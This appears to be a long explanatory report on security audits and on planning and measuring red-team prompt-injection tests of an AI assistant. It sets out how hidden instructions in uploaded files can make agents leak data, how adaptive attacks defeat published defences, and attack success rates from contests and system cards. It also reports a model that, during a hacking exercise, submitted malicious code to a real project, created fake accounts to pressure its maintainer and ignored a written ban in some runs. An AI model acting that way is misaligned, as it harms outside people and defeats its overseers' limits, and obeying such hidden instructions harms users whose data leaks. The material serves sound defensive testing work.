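On 19 March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for a client of Delve published a long accusation against the company. Delve, a San Francisco startup, sells a platform that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the startup wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and gave clients made-up evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without checking them.

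The main evidence is 575 leaked files, 494 of which are SOC 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of the 494 contain the same oddly worded sentence about the client's infrastructure. The files include 259 Type 2 reports, and in every one the auditor couldn't test the same four controls because the relevant event hadn't occurred. If the reports are right, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the audit period. The sentence about incidents is missing the same word in all 259 reports. Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its system.

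Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all of this. The company says it provides software and templates, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes the pre-filled minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit. It also argues that reports naturally overlap when many clients adopt the same standard controls.

That explanation could account for much of the shared wording about controls. It explains the test results less well, because they should depend on what happened at each company. Suppose each client had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. With a 99% chance for each client, it would be about 7%, so the identical results are believable only if almost every client was very unlikely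 to lose a customer. That might be nearly true of young companies with few customers and short audit periods, but according to the reports, none of the clients changed key staff either.

But many of the leaked files were drafts, and a draft with the results filled in doesn't prove that nobody tested the controls later. DeepDelver replies that the final reports they compared matched the drafts apart from the signature. If that holds across the collection, the most charitable reading is that auditors did real tests but left standard text in place of their findings, in which case a customer still couldn't rely on the reports.

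The accountants' institute has since issued guidance on this pattern, without mentioning Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an audit firm fails to meet professional standards if it doesn't tailor its work to each client and produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five of a firm's reports with one another. The institute planned to contact reviewers of SOC 2 audit firms from 1 June 2026. A customer with many suppliers can likewise compare two reports from the same auditor.

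Delve has kept to its denial, stating in early April that it had "never signed an audit report", according to a news item carried by Infinity Compliance. Infinity Compliance also reported that Delve had by then parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Delve also announced support measures for customers. None of this shows whether the auditors did the work. The question affects people well beyond Delve's clients, because at least one public company reportedly cited its SOC 2 status in filings with the US securities regulator, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

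Anyone who doubts a report can ask for some of the underlying evidence. IANS Research suggests that companies pick five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that the evidence for each exists and is current. A large customer could ask to watch a supplier do this. Such a small sample will often miss occasional lapses, but it is likely to reveal that much of the evidence was made up. If half the evidence didn't exist, ten random checks would all succeed only about one time in a thousand.

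### Would a sound audit have caught the LiteLLM attack?

One of Delve's clients was LiteLLM, which makes an AI gateway. This is a program that passes requests from a company's software to models from different developers. A gateway holds the keys to all of those models, so it is an attractive target. LiteLLM claimed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of its software that stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

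LiteLLM suspected that the attackers had come in through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that it ran in its automated build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy shortly before. With access to the build process, they could obtain the credential for publishing new versions and release their own, without changing the code that LiteLLM's developers had reviewed.

A SOC 2 auditor reviews a past period, so the auditor couldn't have spotted a malicious release on the day it appeared, but could have found the weakness that made it possible. The criteria cover access rights and changes to software, so a good auditor might have asked which people and programs could publish a release, how long the credential stayed valid, and whether the build process installed outside tools without checking them. But the auditor could also have sampled only changes that went through the approval process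 and passed the control, because the attackers' release bypassed that process.

An ordinary attack test of the product would probably have missed it too, because testers who attacked the gateway in February would have worked on a clean version. A red-team test that included the build process might well have found the publishing credential, since testers with that scope look for this kind of route. Either method could therefore have helped, but only if its scope had included the release process.

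Poor auditing did not necessarily cause the theft, since companies with careful auditors also depend on outside tools, and an attacker who controls one of those tools starts from a trusted position. LiteLLM still decided to replace Delve and have its certifications redone. A news item reproduced in Simplify's *Delve Technologies* reports that the company planned to use Vanta, another compliance platform, and an independent auditor.

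The supplier list in a SOC 2 report is limited to companies that provide a service, such as cloud hosting. If the company in this case had built its assistant on a free software package like LiteLLM's, the list probably wouldn't include the package. The customer would also have to ask for a list of software components.

### Does certification reduce harm?

Certification can still be useful. The scanning experiment offers some evidence of this, because meeting each service's requirements left the shop safer than doing nothing would have. To satisfy the strictest service, the researchers had to remove 22 of the 29 detectable flaws, and even the weakest made them close a database that anyone could enter without a password.

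The best-known figure on actual losses comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the UK government. The government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access limits and malware protection. At the basic level, an assessor reviews a questionnaire that the organisation fills in, and the "Plus" level adds hands-on technical tests.

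Because the comparison isn't an experiment, the organisations that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms 10%, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the claim rates are 1.9% and 8.2%. Certified firms would make 77% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect.

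The insurance could also distort the figure. Small UK organisations that certify their whole business can receive a basic cyber policy with the certificate. If the comparison includes those policies, some holders may not claim because they have forgotten they are covered. Differences in size and industry could bias the result in either direction. A more convincing study would follow the same organisations before and after certification, or compare firms whose contracts required certification with similar firms just outside the requirement.

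Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed the Cyber Essentials controls directly, which avoided the problem of comparing different firms. They took 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and assessed whether the controls would protect small businesses against them. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of the vulnerabilities. This is good reason to think that the controls work against common attacks when a business actually operates them, but the study couldn't guarantee that every certificate holder does.

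Basic certification probably prevents some ordinary break-ins, though likely fewer than the 92% figure suggests. The evidence gives little indication of how well certification protects an AI assistant, because a hidden instruction can work even when the software is up to date and the assistant uses only approved permissions.

### Officials' confidence and test results in US weapon systems

In an older and unusually well-documented case, testers defeated controls that people had trusted. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, described it in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018. The GAO reviewed security tests of weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials responsible for them.

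Nearly every system tested during development had vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission, and testers often found them with simple tools. In one test, a team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Many officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. Officials at one agency couldn't point to any test results to support their confidence, and instead gave GAO a list of the controls they had put in place.

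One of the tests shows how such a list can mislead. The system gave users different permissions according to their roles, as it should, so an auditor who checked only the roles would have found nothing wrong. But the system didn't encrypt its internal communications, which let an ordinary user read an administrator's password and log in with it.

The officials' objection had some merit. Testers sometimes start with access that an outsider would first have to obtain, and success from that position doesn't show that an outsider could get in. But a foreign intelligence service has far more time and money than a test team. GAO also noted that the tests were limited in scope, so the known vulnerabilities were probably only part of the total. Programmes also didn't always fix the vulnerabilities they knew about. In one case, testers found that a programme had fixed only one of 20 from an earlier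 assessment.

The comparison is limited because the weapons were still in development and GAO was comparing test results with officials' beliefs, not with formal audit opinions. Its later reports describe partial improvement. In 2020 GAO found that weapon programmes applied security practices inconsistently. In 2021 it reported that the Defense Department had expanded its testing, guidance and access to experts, but had awarded some contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor could meet every term of such a contract and still deliver a weapon that testers could take over.

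## Planning an attack test on a live AI system

If the two sides don't agree before an attack test on what a realistic attack would be, anyone whose system fails can call the test unrealistic, as some of the weapons officials did. Penetration testers therefore begin with written rules of engagement, which set out the target, the attacker to imitate and the permitted methods. This step seems less common in AI testing. In the review that Sinha and colleagues used, none of the AI papers described any preparation before the attack, though some teams may have prepared without reporting it.

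In the invented case, the company has its SOC 2 report, but the customer still wants to know whether a hidden instruction could make the assistant email the customer's file to a stranger. The company decides to pay for an attack test in February 2027.

### What to attack

The cheapest option is to test the model alone. Testers send it documents with hidden instructions and count how often the model follows those instructions. They can do this thousands of times without accessing customer files, and the results can help a company choose between two models. But the model on its own has no files to leak and no way to send email, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve through the assistant.

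A test of the application covers the assistant as the company built it, with its system prompt, search function, permissions and email tool. Testers can send in a letter, let the assistant find it and see whether an email goes out. They would also look for ordinary software flaws, for instance in the web page where customers upload their letters.

A test of the whole organisation also covers the staff, the help desk, the cloud accounts and the process for releasing software. It comes closest to a real attack, and it is the only option that provides evidence about the company's resistance claim. It also costs the most, and a team that gets in early through the help desk may never test the assistant.

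Attackers target the weakest part of a system, so a test of the model alone would be poor main evidence for the company. Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating, before the test, what each asset is worth and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. Here the customer files are worth the most, so the test should include every part of the application that can read them. An application test fits the customer's question best, and the company can pay for an organisation-wide test later if it wants evidence for the resistance claim.

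### Which attacker to imitate

RAND, a US research organisation, ranks attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defined the levels, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied them to the theft of AI research ideas.

| Level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
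|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC3 (insiders) | Disgruntled employees | Far fewer than a syndicate | Varies | Far less than a syndicate | Access to sensitive systems |
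| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits for each level. They describe an operation, so the same attacker can appear at several levels. For example, a capable hacker group that attacks targets at random counts as OC2.

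The outsider in the assistant's threat model, who works alone for up to four weeks with public tools, is roughly OC2. Imitating a stronger attacker, such as a syndicate, would cost the company much more, though a system that withstands a syndicate should also withstand a lone hacker. Weak attackers already have plenty of options. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings, gullible staff and compromised software packages. They were rating the theft of research, but the same methods can be used to steal customer files.

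The levels measure people and money, but AI tools may change how much one person can do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tools speed up attacks and let attackers deceive people on a larger scale. "Publicly available tools" in the threat model should therefore include AI tools, and the testers should be free to use them.

### Tests against criminal syndicates and states

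A developer that wants to protect the weights of a leading model will find it harder to hire testers. According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. This is a professional judgement, but it is easy to believe because RAND defines OC5 as a billion-dollar operation, and few customers would pay for even one per cent of that.

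The paper argues that AI developers also lack a common specification for tests at this level. A developer can give its red team too little money, forbid the most effective methods, ignore the findings and still announce that it passed. The authors propose written requirements for each attacker level, which would cover:

- **Team:** its size, the depth of its expertise and the length of the test. Members should understand both ordinary security and AI systems, including the servers that run the model, the training process and internal AI tools that an intruder could use.
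- **Resources:** a stated number of person-years and a stated operating budget.
- **Permissions:** whether the team may run malicious code, deceive staff, test physical security and use real or simulated human spies.
- **Repairs:** deadlines according to severity, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. The specification should also cover weaknesses that the team found but couldn't exploit, and say when a developer needs to redesign a system instead of patching it.

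Some authors could profit from these proposals. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own part of it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The paper discloses all of this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. A panel of experts ranked the red-team specifications second for cost-effectiveness among the paper's priorities, but Irregular's researchers had helped design the panel's workshop. One of Irregular's founders also co-wrote the 2024 report that defined the attacker levels.

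The OC5 gap is plausible regardless of who points it out, and requirements for adequate time and a retest would help any customer. The proposal to pre-approve elite red teams deserves more suspicion because a short list of approved firms would protect those firms from competition.

### Starting access, secrecy and goals

Testers can start with nothing, like the outsider in the threat model, or the company can give them a head start, such as a staff login or the system prompt. Starting with nothing tests the whole attack route, and a success is hard to dismiss as unrealistic. But the testers may spend most of their paid time on a first step that a patient attacker would manage eventually.

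A head start lets testers reach the deeper parts of the system in the time available. It is also the most practical way to approximate an OC5 attacker. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the team insider credentials, physical access, detailed knowledge of the system, and the kind of network access that an attacker could gain through a flaw no one else knows about. However, a successful attack then shows only what an attacker could do with the same head start. Testers can reduce this problem by recording what help each attack needed and retrying it without that help.

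The assistant's test also needs a tester to play the employee whose question leads the assistant to the malicious letter. This tester should ask the questions that staff normally ask. Whoever writes the malicious letters shouldn't choose the questions, because they could too easily pick one that suits the attack.

The company then decides whether to tell its security staff. If they know, they can help the testers and are less likely to mistake the test for a break-in, but the company won't find out whether they would have noticed the attack. With a secret test, the company can find this out, but the staff might shut down the assistant or call the police. If they guess that a test is under way, they might ignore a real attack. At least two managers should know about the test, and the testers should be able to reach one of them at any hour. After a secret test, the testers and the security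 staff can go through the logs together and look for the moment when an alert should have appeared.

The plan needs a definition of success that two people would apply in the same way. For example, an attack could count as successful if text from a planted file arrives at an address that the testers control. This matches the harm that the customer fears, while "the assistant behaves insecurely" is too vague. Testers should record partial successes separately. If the assistant fetches the wrong file but doesn't send it, some safeguard may have worked, and the company will want to know which one. The plan should also fix the number of attempts, since a model may refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time.

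### Production or a test copy

Only the live system (production) has the real permissions, settings and monitoring. A test copy tends to differ in ways that matter for security. An administrator may have given the copy's account access to ten files instead of 5,000, switched off its email tool or never connected it to the alert system. The copy may also use an older system prompt or a different version of the model. An attack can therefore fail on the copy and succeed in production, or the other way round.

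An attack test on a live system can do real damage. It may expose customers' private files to the testers and to any AI service they use. A flood of test requests could slow the assistant down for staff. A successful attack might send an email to someone outside the company who never agreed to take part. And if the testers leave a planted letter in the search index or memory, an employee's innocent question could set off the attack a month later.

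On a copy of the live system, testers can make thousands of attempts, try destructive attacks and reset the system after each one. They should usually do most of the work there and then repeat a few attacks in production, including some that failed on the copy, since the copy's settings may have been the reason. Before the test, someone should list every difference between the two systems' prompts, model versions, permissions, tools and filters.

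People can also be wrong about whether a copy is isolated. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which evaluators told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, describes a similar case at OpenAI. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and the model broke into that site. OpenAI's partner in the evaluation was Irregular, which employs three people who co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Irregular has since fixed the fault and notified those affected.

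Two easy precautions would help. Testers can try to reach an outside address from the copy before they start. They can also give fictional targets names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no public website can use it.

### Permission, dummy data and clean-up

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, so the testers need written authorisation before they start. Someone with the power to grant it should sign the document, which should name the testers, dates, systems and methods. SC Media's list of what a contract normally covers also includes systems that are off limits, login details, stop conditions, and what happens to the evidence afterwards. The commentary argues that if the testing firm discovers months later that it set up a test environment wrongly, customers should also have the right to know whether the fault affected their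 test. To tell them, the firm has to keep a record of the configuration it used.

The company can authorise attacks only on systems it controls, but the assistant also depends on a cloud provider and a model developer. Large cloud providers generally let customers test their own systems under published rules, which usually forbid attempts to overload the service. The model developer's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and its monitoring may flag the testers' prompts as abuse. If the developer then suspended the company's account, the live assistant would stop working. The company should therefore get the developer's written consent and use a separate account for the test copy.

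Dummy data lets testers demonstrate a theft without taking real customer data. The company creates invented customers and puts a unique phrase in each one's file. The testers write letters from one invented customer that ask the assistant for another's file. If the phrase from that file appears in an outgoing email, the attack worked. The phrases also make it easier to find leftover dummy data after the test.

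This protection is incomplete in production, because the assistant's account can still read all 5,000 real files and might fetch the wrong one. A mail gateway that delivers test emails only to the testers' own addresses would contain most such mistakes without changing the assistant's behaviour, since the assistant would still send the email.

Stop conditions define when the testers should pause without discussing it first. The testers should stop if they see a real customer's data, a message reaches an outsider, the service slows down, or they find signs of a genuine intruder. They should also report a serious flaw immediately if someone else could exploit it before the final report is delivered.

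Clean-up means removing the planted letters, the test accounts and every copy of the letters' text in the search index, memory and backups. The company also replaces any password or key that the testers saw. It should keep the logs, because the auditor may ask for them and the company will need them to understand what happened.

### AI agents as testers

Testers can hand part of the work to AI agents, which can try far more attacks than a person could, but an agent may not keep to the agreed target. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with open internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*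 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that a test environment must prevent harm even if a model attempts it.

A written ban may not be enough to prevent an attack. In a later simulation, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary the model used to resume its work, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would more often put such a ban in the prompt, where it might work better. AISI's *Incident Report* had already announced tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block actions outside the agreed scope.

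Three US agencies published voluntary practices with a similar emphasis in October 2026. The practices are meant for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but much of the advice suits any test that uses one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI stands for "super intelligence") lists the main measures. Operators should let an agent connect only to approved addresses, use disposable machines where possible, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. They should use AI for red-teaming only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. This is a good reason to use AI agents only on the assistant's test copy and have people carry out the attacks in production.

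### A test plan for the invented assistant

| Item | The company's plan |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | "Instructions hidden in one customer's file do not make the assistant email another customer's data to an outside address." |
| Target | The assistant's model, system prompt, search function, file-store account and email tool, and the page where customers upload letters |
| Out of scope | The suppliers' own systems, the help desk, staff phones and attempts to overload the service. The test therefore can't establish the resistance claim. |
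| Attacker | One outsider with public tools, including AI tools (about OC2) |
| Team and time | Two testers for four weeks, with experience of both AI and ordinary software. One plays the attacker and the other plays an employee. |
| Week 1 | Test copy. The attacker has only an ordinary customer's account. |
| Weeks 2 and 3 | Test copy. The attacker also has the system prompt and a diagram of the system. |
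| Week 4 | Production. The testers repeat the attacks that worked on the copy and a few that failed there. |
| Who knows | The head of security, the assistant's administrator and the managing director, but not the security analysts |
| Success | The unique phrase from another invented customer's file arrives at the testers' outside address. If the assistant fetches the file but doesn't send it, the testers record a partial success. |
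| Permission | The managing director signs the authorisation, the model developer consents in writing, and the testers follow the cloud provider's rules. |
| Safeguards | Twenty invented customers, a mail gateway that delivers test emails only to the testers, and AI agents on the copy only, with a list of approved addresses |
| Stop conditions | A real customer's data appears, a message reaches an outsider, the assistant slows down for staff, or someone finds signs of a real intruder. Either tester or any of the three managers can stop the test. |
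| Clean-up | Within two days, the administrator removes the letters and accounts, replaces any exposed keys, and searches the index, memory and backups for the unique phrases. The company keeps the logs. |
| Repairs | Two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones. The testers then repeat each successful attack and try variants of it. |

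## Running the attacks and counting the results

In February 2027, the two testers start by mapping the test copy of the system. From an ordinary customer's account, the outsider can learn which file types the upload page accepts, how soon a new letter reaches the search index, and whether error messages reveal the software behind the page. In the second week, the testers compare their map with the company's diagram. Anything missing from the diagram, such as a store where the search index keeps copies of letters, deserves a closer look, because an auditor who worked from the diagram would have missed it.

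### Ordinary software and accounts

Before they write a malicious letter, the testers try attacks that could work on any web application. They try to open another customer's letter by altering a request to the upload page, search public code for the company's passwords, and check whether the internet-facing servers run software with known flaws. These attempts test the access limits directly. If the testers get a backup, they also try to read it, which tests the encryption. A backup stored in the same folder as its key could pass a check of the encryption setting even though a thief could read all of it.

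AI tools have become good at this part of the work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5.2 try to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and it found 89.6% of them. This is easier than finding new ones if the model read about some of them in training. The widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks penetration testing, so testers who want to use Mythos have to apply to Anthropic.

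### Direct and hidden instructions

In direct prompt injection, the tester who plays the employee types instructions into the assistant's chat window to try to make it break its rules. These attempts don't count towards the company's claim, because the outsider in the threat model has no staff login and couldn't make them. They are still an easy way to find out what the assistant can be made to do. The tester can also repeat the auditor's access check by asking for a file that this employee has no right to open. If the file store blocks the request, the access limit works even when the model follows the tester's instructions. If only the model's refusal protects the file, that protection depends on how the model responds to the wording of the request.

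To test hidden prompt injection, the outsider uploads a letter from one of the invented customers, then the employee asks an ordinary question about that customer. The testers vary where the instruction appears in the letter, who seems to have written it and how much it resembles normal business. After each attempt on the copy, they reset the assistant's memory and the index so one letter can't affect the next result.

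When an attempt makes the assistant misbehave, the testers follow it as far as they can. They check whether it can reach one file or all of them, and whether the attacker's instruction stays in memory and affects later conversations. If the assistant fetches a file but won't email it, they look for other ways to get its contents out, such as a link or an image in the assistant's answer. Encryption rarely stops the attack here, because the assistant has already received the text in readable form.

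The testers also write down the exact time of each successful attack. On the copy, the administrator then tries to reconstruct the attack from the logs alone. In production, where the security analysts don't know about the test, the testers wait two working days to see whether anyone investigates.

Sometimes the company's logs contain no trace of an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A crafted email could make the feature search a user's inbox and send private data to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. The company's testers should therefore check which of the assistant's actions take place on a supplier's servers, and whether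 the supplier would share its logs of those actions.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a goal defined beforehand. If 3 out of 200 letters get another customer's data sent to the testers' address, the rate is 1.5%. Because a model's responses vary, *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a framework for automated security tests, recommends running each test several times under the same conditions and combining the results.

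*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that the rate can change from one session to the next, and that it means little if the attacks don't suit the application. A banking assistant may resist a thousand requests for help making dangerous chemicals and still reveal an account balance. For the same reason, two products' rates don't show which is safer unless both faced comparable attacks.

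Testers often use another model to decide which attempts succeeded, because reading thousands of answers takes too long. The grader in AVISE, which judged whether a model had given harmful instructions, was right 92% of the time. That would be too inaccurate for measuring rare successes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the grader is wrong about 8% of successes and 8% of failures. It would report about 88 successes, of which about 79 would be false. The company's plan avoids this problem by counting an attempt as a success only if a unique phrase arrives at the testers' address.

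Suppose the testers have these results after three weeks:

| Series on the test copy | Attempts | Assistant fetched another customer's file | Phrase arrived outside | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks from public collections, each tried once | 300 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 letters written for this assistant, each tried 30 times | 900 | 38 | 9 | 1% |

All nine successes come from the same letter. In the fourth week, the testers try that letter ten times in production, and it works twice. The logs record both emails, but no alert reaches the analysts and nobody investigates.

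### From 0 in 300 to 63%

The bound for clean audit samples applies to the first row as well, and puts the true success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In an audit, a deviation rate of 1% may be tolerable. But an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. So 300 attempts without a success are compatible with an attacker who is more likely than not to succeed within 100 letters. To show with the same confidence that the chance of success within 100 letters is less than 5%, the testers would have to show that *p* is below about 0.05%, which requires some 5,800 attempts without a success. That is feasible on a test copy, at least for automated attempts.

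Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but those in the second row of the table were far from independent. The average success rate was 1%, but one letter worked in 9 of 30 attempts and the other 29 letters never worked. If that letter kept working at the same rate, an attacker who found it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding within ten tries, while an attacker using one of the others could send it a hundred times without success.

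The same pattern appeared in a real test when Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tests, attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts overstates the average chance of success when some targets are harder than others, because repeated failures tend to happen on the hard ones. It can also understate the chance when a person learns from each failure.

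Sampling is the other weak point. An auditor can draw 25 access grants at random from a complete list, but there is no list of all the letters that someone might write. The 300 known attacks came from public collections, which the model's developer has probably read. The 1% bound therefore covers only attacks like those in the collections, and an attacker will look for different ones.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

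An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

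The researchers attacked each defence with whichever methods they thought most likely to work. In their automated attacks, a program proposed attack texts, scored the model's responses and altered the most promising texts for the next round. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can be fooled.

Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time:

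- **Instructions to the model:** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against a standard set of fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. Against the adaptive search they rose above 95% for both.
- **Training:** MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of attacks. Its success rate went from 2% on the fixed attacks to 96%.
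- **Filters:** Four products or research tools scan text for signs of an attack. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
- **Hidden checks:** MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless task and compares the actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

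On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together broke every scenario, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, since hundreds of people could try and only one had to succeed.

The attackers also had advantages that the outsider in the company's threat model lacks. They had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their search could use the filter's confidence that a text was malicious. Someone who mails letters to a company gets no such feedback and may not even learn that an attempt failed. An outsider would therefore probably do worse than these figures suggest, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because an attacker can often set up a similar assistant and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

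The company's testers adapt by finding out why each letter failed and writing the next one accordingly. They get the system prompt in the second week partly to help them do this. Nasr and colleagues recommend that human testers receive details of every defence in the system. If the company later adds a filter that blocks the successful letter, testers would learn very little by repeating only that letter.

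Developers have begun to automate this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack agents, using the model's own successes and failures. The model proposes an injection, tests it in a simulator, and revises it based on how the target reasons and acts. In one attack it found, a planted email made a browser agent send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office message. OpenAI trained the agent to catch this kind of attack, but conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away completely.

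### The 2025 agent competition

The largest public evidence on human attackers comes from a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, published that July, gives the results. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records. They didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw at once whether an attempt had worked. They shared $171,800 in prizes. AI graders judged the attempts first, and human experts from the institute heard appeals.

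The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one supplier's rate per session with another's rate per attempt could easily choose the less secure product.

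Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For leaks of confidential information, the harm that the company's customer fears, the figures were 29.8% and 7.8%. Every model broke each type of rule in the contest at least once. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and neither were models that spent longer reasoning.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt at each, the attacks broke 20% to 60% of the targeted rules, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, they broke close to 100% for most models. These rates overstate what a newcomer would achieve, because the organisers had selected attacks already known to work. But the results show that attacks developed against one model often work on another, especially if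 the first model was hard to break. An outsider can therefore practise on a different model and send the company only the attacks that worked.

The contest paid skilled people to attack simulated agents for a month, so its rates don't measure everyday risk. Three of the model developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also sponsored it. Gray Swan has since held a competition on hidden instructions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US government AI testing institutes.

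### Prompt injection results in 2026

The rates from 2025 no longer describe the leading models. Developers publish a "system card" reporting the safety tests of each major model, and the cards from 2026 show large improvements. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Gray Swan's benchmark of hidden instructions. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 attempts for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Other companies' models did considerably worse, with rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

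The *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on the same kind of external benchmark.

OpenAI has also made rapid progress by its own measure. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts and direct ones in about 0.05%. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that hidden attacks succeeded against the newer model 0.21% of the time and direct ones 0.01%. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

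An 18-fold reduction in a month is impressive, but some of it may come from the way OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red in both training and evaluation, so a model could learn to resist GPT-Red better than it resists people. To check for this with jailbreaks, OpenAI included attackers that it had kept out of training, and the model improved against those too. It also had Gray Swan test the model against hidden instructions, and that result is a better guide for customers than the internal figure. Even at a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent.

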